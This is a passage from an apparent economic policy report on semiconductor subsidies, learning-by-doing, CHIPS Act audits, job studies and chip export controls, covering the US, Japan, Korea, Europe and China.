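|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | DRAM, 1974–92 | About 20% | A third as much per chip as from own output, at home or abroad | Clear in two of seven generations |
| Gruber | EPROM | Not comparable | Less than from own output, and similar at home and abroad | Widespread |
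| Goldberg and colleagues | Foundry chips other than memory, 2004–19 | About 22% | A seventh as much per wafer, from foundries abroad | About a fifth as much per wafer as in the same technology |

Goldberg and colleagues used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of companies that design chips and buy them from foundries. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies. It records the price, quantity and technical features of each order and the foundry's country, but not the foundry's name. As in the DRAM study, they had to infer costs from prices.

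Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on which sources of learning the model includes. It is 4.5% if a foundry can learn only from its own output in the same technology. Allowing it to learn from its other technologies raises the rate to 12.4%, and allowing it to learn from foundries abroad raises it to 22.3%, with a margin of error from about 16% to 28%.

Prices for the 90-nanometer chip generation show the reason for the difference. Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later with a much lower price, which fell slowly. In a model without cross-border learning, China's slow decline implies that foundries learn little. In the full model, its low starting price reflects knowledge that China had gained from Taiwan and Japan.

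China's low starting price could also have come from a subsidy that was generous at first and shrank as costs fell. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, but point out that every later entrant in a second technology group also started with lower prices than the leaders. Their own finding that most chip-producing governments subsidize their industries weakens this evidence, because later entrants in several countries could also have had start-up support. The finding that learning crosses borders is plausible and agrees with the DRAM evidence, but the estimated size of the effect depends on attributing low entry prices to learning rather than subsidies.

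Cross-border learning also reduces how much a subsidy can lower a firm's costs. In the invented case, suppose that foundries abroad had already made a million wafers of the same kind. The firm learns a seventh as much from each of these as from one of its own, so they would give it the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of experience before the year began. If foundries abroad made nothing more that year, the firm's unit cost would end the year at 88% of the starting level without the subsidy and 84% with it. The extra 50,000 wafers would therefore cut its unit cost by 4 percentage points rather than 6.

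Goldberg and colleagues suspect that chip designers such as Nvidia and equipment makers such as ASML spread knowledge by working with foundries in several countries. This fits their historical claim that chip industries outside the United States needed foreign technology. Their data cannot show whether the knowledge moved this way or through licenses, joint projects or hiring. They measure learning by foundries, so their results do not show whether a country learns anything by buying AI chips.

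### Inferring subsidies from prices

With the same model, Goldberg and colleagues count as a subsidy any cost advantage over Taiwan that wages, technology, quality and experience don't explain. They estimate that from 2004 to 2019 this unexplained advantage averaged 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in Korea, 6.3% in China, 6.2% in Singapore, 4.9% in Europe and 4.3% in the United States. By this measure, China's support was in line with that of other Asian producers.

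The estimates cover support for production but not for research, and end before the large subsidy packages governments have announced since 2020. They also depend on Taiwan being a good benchmark. TSMC may have charged more than its rivals because customers valued its reliability or had no other supplier. If the model did not fully account for this, it would overstate Taiwan's costs and make every other country look subsidized.

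Goldberg and colleagues also counted the support that governments announced from 2010 to 2022, which came to $42 for every $1,000 of average annual output in China and $51 in South Korea. Both figures are shaky. China's implies a total of about $500 billion, most of which is based on a market research firm's estimates of provincial spending. Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm compiled them. Nearly all of Korea's figure comes from a single $72 billion package announced in 2021.

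Dividing subsidies by the size of the economy is a sensible way to judge a government's effort, but not the effect on foreign competitors, who face all of the subsidized output regardless of the economy's size. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's current abstract that China's support is not exceptional for its market size, but foreign chipmakers can still have reason to worry about the total amount.

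### The 1986 agreement: a price floor for rivals

American companies that sold chips on the open market supplied all of the DRAM bought in the United States in 1975. By 1986 they supplied 5%, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Prices collapsed in 1985. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986 and their Japanese rivals lost $4 billion. Intel, Mostek and Motorola left the DRAM business.

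American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. In July 1986 Japan agreed to stop dumping in the United States and other markets, and to help foreign firms win 20% of its own chip market within five years. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, recounts that the United States soon decided Japan was breaking the agreement. In March 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

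The agreement in effect set a minimum price for Japanese chips outside Japan. This clashed with how firms price when they expect to learn from production. Making early chips helps a firm make later ones more cheaply, so selling the first chips below cost can make sense. A rule against selling below current cost treats this as unfair trade.

*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) argues that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor guaranteed memory makers unusually high profits, about 90% of which went to Japanese firms. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals.

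Irwin and Klenow estimated that the agreement had about the same effect as raising Japanese firms' costs by 25% for 64K and 256K chips and by about 6% for the newer 1M chip. They compared Japanese firms with others after the middle of 1987, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes at that time, such as the fall in the dollar, which made Japanese production more expensive in dollar terms.

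Memory prices soared in 1988, when demand for computers recovered. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem set up a lobby against the agreement in 1989, and the two governments dropped its dumping provisions when they renegotiated it in 1991. Some American firms benefited. Micron, which made only DRAM, earned profits of almost 24% of sales in 1989, about twice Intel's rate.

The agreement may have helped Korean firms in more ways than by raising Japanese prices. Kenneth Flamm argued in 1996 that Japanese firms had held back investment in new capacity while the agreement was in force. He had also concluded that the only period when memory makers were certainly short of capacity was from the third quarter of 1988 to the second quarter of 1989, which overlaps with the surge in prices. If he is right, the agreement helped create a shortage that Korean firms could fill. But Korean firms had licensed technology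 and begun to build before 1986, so they would probably have entered without the agreement, perhaps more slowly and with lower profits.

The promise to open Japan's market was more successful by its own measure, as foreign firms' share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, although it fluctuated afterwards. Critics objected that governments were fixing market shares instead of removing barriers. If Baldwin and Krugman were right that the closed market had created Japan's exporters, this part of the agreement addressed the cause of the problem, but several years too late to save most American DRAM makers.

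### When a subsidy race is wasteful

When one country subsidizes its chipmakers, buyers everywhere can benefit from lower prices. Chipmakers in other countries lose sales but may learn from the subsidized firms. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the world can be better off even if those foreign chipmakers lose more than they gain, if the subsidy lowers prices enough. But the world can lose if production moves to less efficient firms, or if a subsidized firm becomes powerful enough to raise its prices.

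Martín Espejo (2026) describes industrial policy as increasingly competitive, with governments acting in sequence. Whether such a race is wasteful depends largely on whether it increases production or only divides it. Suppose one firm would make all 400,000 wafers of a certain kind, but two governments subsidize rival firms that make 200,000 each instead. With a learning rate of 22% and no spillovers, each firm's unit cost is 28% higher than the single producer's would have been. If each firm learns from the other at the rate Goldberg and colleagues estimate, the cost is still 22% higher.

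If the subsidies instead lead each firm to make 400,000 wafers, each firm's unit cost is about 5% lower than the single producer's, because it also learns from its rival. But taxpayers have paid for twice as many wafers, so the subsidies are worthwhile only if buyers have a use for the extra ones. Competition may also lower prices, and a second source of supply is useful if the first one fails.

Baldwin and Krugman simulated a related case in which the United States and Japan both closed their markets to 16K chips. The simulation had twelve firms instead of nine, each with a smaller market and higher costs. Prices rose in both countries, especially in Japan, and both countries were worse off. Steep learning curves give governments more reason to intervene, but they also make it more expensive to split the market.

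Subsidies can also be worthwhile as insurance against trade disruptions. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao 2024) models advanced foundries that must decide where to build before they know whether trade will be disrupted. During a disruption, a foundry can sell only in places where it has a plant. When a disruption is unlikely, the best American subsidy is small, because American taxpayers pay for capacity that also serves foreign buyers. In the model, the CHIPS Act's 25% investment subsidy is the best rate only if the risk of disruption is about 35%, in which case it makes the United States about 6% better off by the model's measure.

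Miao does not estimate the risk of disruption, so the model does not establish that 25% is the right subsidy rate. It shows how likely a government would have to think disruption is to choose that rate. In the model, at a 20% risk, a 25% American subsidy also improves the position of buyers in other countries by 4.6%, mostly because foundries develop new technology sooner.

Miao also simulated a rule like the one in the CHIPS Act that stops recipients from expanding in China. Such a rule can slow the spread of technology to Chinese foundries. It can also help those foundries catch up, because if trade is interrupted, they no longer compete with foreign plants inside China and have more of the home market. Which effect is larger depends on how well the rule stops technology from spreading and how likely a trade disruption is.

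None of these results shows what happens when several governments subsidize chipmakers that learn from one another. Baldwin and Krugman modeled protection rather than subsidies, and Miao's main results concern a subsidy by one country. Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues conclude in *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing* that learning multiplies the effect of a national subsidy and that international competition for buyers weakens it, but they do not say which effect is larger in a subsidy race. In February 2026 Goldberg and colleagues wrote that they were simulating a "subsidy game" between two countries and expected results soon, but the current abstract of their paper does not report any.

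## Audits and job studies of today's chip subsidies

Governments began a new round of chip subsidies before economists could predict how a subsidy race would end. The best-documented program is the American one, created by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, and Congress ordered regular audits of the factory program.

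### What the factory money has bought

GAO reported in August 2026 that Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects by mid-July. That was 89% of the money available. Three of the companies had also received loans worth $6.8 billion.

Commerce pays most companies only after they reach agreed milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or reaching a set level of production. A milestone usually has an expected date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later deadline, after which it loses that payment. Each project also has a final date, after which the government can demand its money back. By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, about half of them by the expected date and all of them by the deadline. Of the 125 milestones still in progress, nine had passed their expected dates. One company had postponed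 two projects by two years to add another elsewhere and open it sooner.

The perfect record on deadlines means little so far, because none of the unfinished milestones was due yet. The payments show more clearly that the program is still at an early stage. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42% of the grants awarded by then, but $7.9 billion of that went to Intel on special terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion awarded to them, or 22%.

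In August 2025, the government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel's shares in return for $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion still unpaid from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from a separate program for secure military chips. Commerce deleted the milestones Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion, the full value of the factory award, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six complete and stopped asking for reports on the old milestones.

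The award covered work in Ohio, where Intel has postponed the opening of its new plant from 2026 to 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that Intel warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. The government can therefore record a project as complete when its plant is still years from making chips.

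The government's Intel shares were worth $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, five times their value at the time of the deal. This large paper gain isn't evidence that Intel built more than it would have otherwise. Earning a return can conflict with expanding production, since shareholders may gain when a company abandons an unprofitable plant. The agreement does discourage Intel from selling its factories, because the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%.

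Commerce has also changed how it judges value for money. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant should cover about 4% of a project's cost or less. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. Samsung's grant remained close to 13% of its planned investment. A lower percentage is better value only if the grant caused the extra investment. If the firm in the earlier invented example had announced a second $500 million plant that it already intended to build, its grant would have fallen from 20% to 10% of its planned investment without causing any additional construction.

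The original contracts had a better safeguard against companies that exaggerated their need for money. For 27 of the first 40 projects, a company had to share its profits with the government if they exceeded an agreed level. Commerce wanted this condition to encourage honest forecasts, because a company that understated its future profits to win a larger grant might have to pay some of the money back. It did not expect to collect much. Commerce has since removed the condition from two projects and revised it for a third.

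The Congressional Research Service lists the subsidy program itself among several reasons why companies have changed their schedules. Commerce signed its first preliminary agreement in December 2023, 16 months after the law passed, and announced its first final award in September 2024. TSMC cited uncertainty over its grant when it delayed its second Arizona fab, and some industry media suggested the same reason for Samsung's delay in Texas. Other projects lacked skilled workers or customers, and Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland in New York required an environmental review. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no publicly recorded final award in June 2026, although Bosch and Powerex had received theirs by mid-July.

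### The research center that closed

The law also required Commerce to create the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the modern counterpart of Sematech, where companies, universities and government agencies would do research and build prototypes together. Workshift, a news site, reports that industry leaders wanted a neutral operator they could trust. Commerce arranged for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center with up to $7.4 billion in federal money.

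Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three sites to help researchers move ideas from university laboratories to production lines. The first, in Albany, New York, was to receive $825 million and give members access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. The other two were to be a prototyping plant in Arizona and a design center in California.

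In a letter of August 25, 2025, Lutnick (2025) told Natcast that its agreement with the government was void. The legal argument rests on a 1945 law that forbids a federal agency to establish a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorized it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, explains the reasoning in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). It points out that the CHIPS Act requires Commerce to establish a center but does not mention a corporation, while another part of the act explicitly requires the Energy Department to set up a nonprofit corporation.

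Commerce chose the committee that picked Natcast's trustees. It gave the trustees a 249-page guide with draft bylaws, which they largely adopted. One official helped write Commerce's plan for the center and choose the committee, then became a trustee and signed the founding documents. The office concluded that Commerce had created Natcast, even though private individuals had filed the papers.

This is a serious argument, but it comes from the government's own lawyers, not a court. The same office acknowledged that it had earlier advised Commerce informally, with strong warnings about the risk, that the arrangement was lawful. It said it had given that advice because it wrongly relied on one of its older opinions.

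Lutnick also complained that the agreement bound later administrations, because the government could not end it at will. A Department of Commerce press release quoted him calling Natcast a "slush fund" for supporters of President Biden. The letter and the press release name former officials among Natcast's leaders but give no example of misspent money. In its reply to members, Natcast (2025) said that Commerce reviewed it weekly, monthly and quarterly and had to approve its budget and its release of money for major projects. It added that its trustees were unpaid and that an independent auditor had approved its accounts.

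This reply answers the charge that Natcast was unaccountable, but it may weaken the legal defense, because the more closely Commerce controlled Natcast, the more the company looked like an arm of the government. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that looser control could have raised a different constitutional problem, because Natcast would have been spending billions of public dollars without enough supervision. Explicit authorization from Congress would have been the safest solution.

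Critics object more to what followed than to the legal reasoning. Goetzel, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, contrasts Natcast's two weeks' notice with the long transition periods that federal programs usually receive. In *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025), former officials said that companies had spent years preparing to take part and many would not do so again. Some had hoped to build an American version of imec, a Belgian research center that was entirely publicly funded when it began in 1984 but got 75% of its budget from industry by 2024. The sources were anonymous, and most had worked on the old plan, so they had reason to defend it. One conceded that the government could reasonably choose either to spend the money quickly or to build a lasting institution.

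Commerce had canceled $7.8 billion of its $11 billion research budget by July 2026, according to GAO. Most of this was Natcast's award. The rest included $285 million for an institute on computer models of chip factories and $100 million for an advanced packaging project. The institute already had more than 100 members. Commerce had spent about $507 million on research programs, of which $347 million went to the government's own laboratories. GAO found that the change at the center cost $64.1 million in administrative expenses and lost at least two years of planning time.

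In April 2026 Commerce published a new charter under which it will run the center itself. A month later Commerce had still not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which the law names as partners. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one.

Meanwhile, Commerce is giving research money directly to companies, often in return for shares. By June 2026 it had made three such awards totaling $900 million, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to use AI to find new chipmaking materials. It had also reached preliminary agreements worth about $2 billion for quantum computing. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes later awards totaling up to $389 million for four companies working mainly on chips that control electric power.

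Evidence from Japanese consortia gives some support to the canceled design. Groups that focused on basic research increased their patenting most, while the new awards seem to favor work that individual companies can soon sell. But Natcast closed before its main research had begun, so nobody can say whether it would have resembled the better Japanese consortia. It was also more vulnerable to a funding cut than Sematech, because nearly all of its money came from one government agency, while Sematech's members shared the costs.

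### Two job studies with different answers

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen estimated the CHIPS Act's effect on jobs in two ways. In *Where the CHIPS Fall* (August 2026), Pinghui Wu and Annie Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which received the most investment and contains Phoenix and the new TSMC and Intel fabs. They found no measurable gain in chip manufacturing jobs there.

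| Study | Places studied | Compared with | Chip manufacturing jobs | Construction jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erten and colleagues, first design | 149 counties with chip facilities | High-tech counties without them | +110 per county (12.7%) | +136 per county |
| Erten and colleagues, second design | 83 counties with fabs | Chip counties without fabs | +180 per county (11.8%) | +203 per county |
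| Wu and Liu | Maricopa County | For each industry, a weighted average of up to 40 counties of similar size in that industry | No measurable change | +9,700 |

Both studies used versions of difference-in-differences that give more weight to comparison counties with similar past employment trends. Erten and colleagues multiplied their county results by the number of counties and estimated about 16,400 chip jobs from the first design and 14,900 from the second. They also estimated 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in construction and supplying industries, though many of the estimates behind that range were too imprecise to rule out no effect. National figures are consistent with the estimates of chip jobs. The industry employed about 185,000 people before the Senate took up the first version of the law in 2021 and about 203,000 in the two years after the final version passed.

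The chip shortage could also explain the rise. Erten and colleagues argue against this because the shortage was already acute in late 2020, while hiring jumped in May or June 2021. Chip companies' shares also rose sharply the day after a senator filed the bill, and employment in Canada's small chip industry only returned to its earlier level. The share prices are good evidence that investors expected subsidies. The gap between the shortage and the hiring is weaker evidence, because companies could easily have taken a few months to decide that high demand would last. National chip employment also fell sharply after mid-2024, so some of the gain may have been temporary.

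Chip manufacturing employment in Maricopa County averaged 2% below the level implied by the comparison counties, and in 2025 it was 7% below, or about 1,300 jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its Arizona workforce as part of a company-wide restructuring. Most of the new jobs were in construction, which had gained 14,900 by 2025, and another 11,600 were in industries that supply fabs. Over the whole period, more than 80% of the supply jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services rather than factories, because TSMC continued to import many materials and machines. Specialized suppliers have little reason to build factories nearby until there are enough local fabs to buy from them.

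These findings are compatible. An average gain of 110 jobs in 149 counties can include a county where one large employer was shrinking. Erten and colleagues' data also stop in January 2025, while Wu and Liu's include the rest of that year, when chip employment was falling in many places.

The choice of comparison counties may matter even more. Wu and Liu compared Maricopa's chip employment with that of other counties that already had chip industries, many of which Erten and colleagues would count as beneficiaries of the law. If the CHIPS Act raised chip employment by 12% in Maricopa and all the comparison counties, Wu and Liu's method would find no effect. Their result therefore shows only that Maricopa gained no more chip jobs than similar places, and the law may still have created jobs there.

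Wu and Liu calculate that federal grants cost about $550,000 for each job that existed in 2025, or nearly $1 million including tax credits. Earlier studies of government spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. Their figure probably overstates the grant cost, because their $14.5 billion for Arizona appears to include all of Intel's factory award, which also paid for work in Oregon and Ohio. But more than half of the jobs they count were temporary construction jobs. The exact cost is uncertain, but it would have to be several times lower for the grants to be a cheap way to create jobs. Both groups of researchers point out that jobs were not the law's main purpose.

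### What moved TSMC to Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with a planned investment of $12 billion, and began building in April 2021. It expected to start production in 2024, then blamed a shortage of skilled installers for a delay to 2025, but volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. Its planned investment had grown to $265 billion by August 2026. In early December its chief executive, C. C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). Most of this money has not yet been spent. By the end of 2025, TSMC and Intel together had spent less than a quarter of the roughly $300 billion they had then committed to the county.

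The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) credits the president with the expansion. He and company leaders broke ground on it that month. Four other influences on the expansion are easier to examine.

- **Grants.** TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was worth more than half of the $12 billion it first planned to invest, but it is less than 2% of $365 billion. The prospect of a grant may have affected TSMC's early plans, since federal officials were already talking to chipmakers before the law passed. It cannot explain much of the growth since then, because the company has announced no increase in its grant.
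- **Tax credits.** The CHIPS Act let companies deduct 25% of the cost of eligible chip plants from their taxes, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. If the whole $100 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant. Only projects that start construction by the end of 2026 are eligible, so TSMC had a strong reason to break ground in December.
- **Tariffs.** In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs on imported chips were a better way to attract factories. TSMC increased its planned investment the same month. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States can import some chips without paying these tariffs, which is a direct incentive to build there.
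- **AI demand.** In late 2025 TSMC reportedly brought forward production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed this to customers' demand for AI chips.

Intel received a larger grant than TSMC, was eligible for the same tax credit and was headquartered in the United States, but it postponed its Ohio plant by four years, citing market demand. Subsidies were evidently not enough without customers. This fits the country histories, in which the presence of demanding customers came closest to distinguishing successes from failures.

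AI demand can explain why TSMC needed more fabs, but not why it put them in Arizona instead of Taiwan. The tax credit and the threat of tariffs better explain the location, and some American customers may also have wanted a supplier outside Taiwan. No study has separated these influences. A reasonable guess is that demand determined most of the size of the expansion, while tax and trade policy affected where and when TSMC built. The grant probably mattered most at the start.

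### Europe, Japan and China

Other governments set themselves more precise targets than the United States did, so it is easier to see how far they have fallen short.

| Program | Target | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act, in force since 2023 | 20% of world chip production by value in 2030 | About €86 billion by 2030, from governments and industry | 9.8% in 2022; official forecast of 11.7% for 2030 |
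| Rapidus, Japan, founded in 2022 | Volume production of 2-nanometer chips in fiscal 2027 | About 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) in public support planned by late 2025 | Working test transistors in July 2025 |
| China's national chip fund, since 2014 | 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, set in a separate industrial plan | About 687 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds | About 23% in 2023 |

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, judged in an April 2025 report on the European program that the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20% target. Reaching it would require the EU to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030. The European Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the expected funding. National governments and companies were to provide the rest, and the Commission had no power to coordinate what they spent.

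The auditors also warned that the program depended on a few large projects, so one cancellation could seriously affect it. Three months later Intel canceled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised almost €10 billion. A smaller plant in Dresden, owned by TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, is going ahead with €5 billion in German aid. It will make older types of chips for car and industrial companies. Europe has many such customers but few buyers for the most advanced chips.

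Rapidus is a much bigger gamble. When eight large Japanese companies founded it, Japan's most advanced plants for logic chips, the kind that process data, were many generations behind the 2-nanometer chips that Rapidus planned to make. Rapidus licensed the technology from IBM and sent engineers to work with IBM in New York, much as Taiwan had sent engineers to RCA. The founders put in only 7.3 billion yen, so at first the state carried nearly all the risk, as Taiwan's government had.

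The test transistors show that Rapidus can reproduce the basic technology, but not what share of its chips will work in volume production or whether customers will buy them when they can already order from TSMC. Japan also paid up to 476 billion yen toward a TSMC plant in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024 and makes older chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that TSMC has since begun a more advanced fab next door. Kumamoto has produced more chips than Rapidus for less public money, but it leaves Japan dependent on a foreign company for the technology.

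China's fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. Its three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, mostly from the state and state-owned firms. The research company IC Insights measured China's self-sufficiency by dividing the value of chips made in China by the value of chips bought there. This share rose from 12.7% in 2011 to 16.7% in 2021, but it includes chips from foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's. Chinese-owned companies supplied only 6.6% of the market in 2021.

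The measure can also understate growth in production, because Chinese factories make many cheap chips, which count for little by value, and the country's purchases were growing quickly. The fund's companies have made technical progress too. SMIC, the foundry that stalled under closer state management, was making 7-nanometer chips by 2023, and the memory maker YMTC came close to the leading edge. However, the Chinese authorities began corruption investigations into several of the fund's senior managers in 2022.

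China clearly missed the 70% target, but we can't infer from that how much the fund achieved. Local governments also spent heavily on chips, and since 2022 American export controls have both limited the machines Chinese chipmakers can buy and given Chinese customers a reason to choose domestic suppliers.

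## Evidence on export controls

Export controls are as hard to judge as subsidies because targeted governments usually respond with public spending, and researchers then see only the combined result. Some older controls at least lasted long enough for their targets to adapt.

### What a control can reach

A government can restrict accelerators, the memory they need, the machines and software that chipmakers use, or access to computing power over the internet. These restrictions work at different speeds. A ban on accelerators limits how much compute a country can add that year. A ban on chipmaking machines changes little at first, since existing fabs keep running. It limits what the country can make several years later.

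| Target | Main suppliers | When it hurts | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia and AMD, using TSMC's fabs | Within months | Smuggling, renting abroad, domestic chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When stockpiles run out | Stockpiling, smuggling, domestic memory |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML; several American and Japanese firms | Over years | Stockpiling, pushing older machines further |
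| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | With the next generation of chips | Older versions, domestic software |
| Remote access | Cloud and data center companies | Almost at once | Smaller rentals, domestic data centers |

An export control works best when the buyer has no other supplier. Suppose a country buys 100 machines a year, 40 of them from the United States. If American firms stop selling and other suppliers can make 30 more, the buyer is short only 10 machines, while the American firms lose 40 sales. If one company makes all 100 and its government refuses to license them, the buyer gets none. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Memory production is nearly as concentrated. Bown and Wang report that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all DRAM, the chips stacked to make high-bandwidth memory.

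The United States doesn't make EUV machines, but nearly every fab relies on some American equipment or software. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the power to require licenses for goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. TSMC complies because it could not run its fabs without that technology. The rule combines many partial American advantages to give the United States close to monopoly power.

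### CoCom and Soviet computers

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods, later including computers, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each enforced the rules on its own companies. The committee lasted until 1994.

The Soviet Union has no good comparison group, so the evidence consists mostly of dates. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies appeared in the early 1970s. Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes a 1985 CIA study which found that Soviet copies of American microprocessors consistently came about five years after the originals. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip that is five years behind has less than a fifth as many.

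The Soviet Union worked around CoCom's export controls by copying Western designs and by buying or stealing Western chips and machines. Copying guaranteed a lag behind the West even when it succeeded, so the controls can't account for the whole lag. Soviet planners chose to copy, and their factories had no consumer market that would have rewarded better yields. The controls probably did further damage to an industry that was already weak.

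*Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by a National Academies panel, estimated that national security export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. The estimate depends on guesses about sales that firms would otherwise have made. The panel especially criticized controls that the United States applied alone, because foreign suppliers could fill the orders. Controls that allies agreed on could also fail. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from a Norwegian firm, although Japan and Norway were both CoCom members.

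### Japan's chemicals and Korea's chipmakers

In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licenses for sales to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japan cited concerns about how South Korea handled sensitive goods. South Korea viewed the move as retaliation for court rulings that had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced laborers.

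This case allows a better comparison than CoCom because Japan restricted some products and not others. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) uses monthly customs data to compare the change in exports of the restricted chemicals with the change in other Japanese exports. It finds a large and lasting fall for hydrogen fluoride but no similar effect on the other two chemicals. Korean trade figures also show imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride falling 86%, from about $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020.

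Korean chipmakers kept producing under Japan's export controls. They bought hydrogen fluoride elsewhere, and domestic firms such as Soulbrain and SK Materials expanded or started production. Japan remained the dominant supplier of photoresists, although Korea began to buy some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace, plausibly because several companies could purify it to the necessary standard, while only a few, mostly Japanese, could make the most advanced resists. But Japan approved some resist shipments within weeks, so the controls did not fully test Korea's dependence.

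Japan lifted the special licensing in March 2023, by which time Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers had lost much of their Korean business. Korea had friendly suppliers elsewhere and some of the world's best process engineers, so it could replace a chemical much more quickly than China could replace an EUV machine.

### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a license to sell to it. Foreign firms could mostly keep selling to it, and Huawei's revenue rose by 19% in 2019 and 4% in 2020. During 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping them that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion.

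Huawei's accounts alone cannot rule out other causes. Its sale of the Honor phone brand in late 2020 removed some revenue, though it sold Honor because of the chip restrictions. The contrast between the two stages is still informative, because Huawei kept growing while it could use TSMC and shrank after it lost access.

Huawei took about three years to find a substitute for the phone chips TSMC had made for it. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, a generation TSMC had been producing since 2018. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024. Huawei also got around the rule by ordering from TSMC through intermediary companies. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators this way before it discovered the diversion in late 2024. Some of China's apparent progress in AI chips therefore depended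 on manufacturing in Taiwan.

Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, measured the effect on American suppliers when any of their Chinese customers, not only Huawei, came under export controls. Compared with other firms, these suppliers saw their share prices fall relative to the market, a total loss of about $130 billion in value. Their borrowing, profits and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that Washington had not targeted, and the study found no sign that they found replacements in the United States or allied countries. The $130 billion reflects the losses investors expected, not a count of lost sales.

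### American rules since October 2022

The US export rules of October 2022 covered all of China instead of a list of companies. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips that fell just under the limits, and the US government has been revising the rules since.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced accelerators and chipmaking machines going to China |
| October 2023 | New limits that caught Nvidia's slower versions; licenses for Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate |
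| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Commerce decided in May not to enforce |
| April to August 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, then licenses in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access; licenses for five more countries; most of the AI Diffusion Rule repealed |

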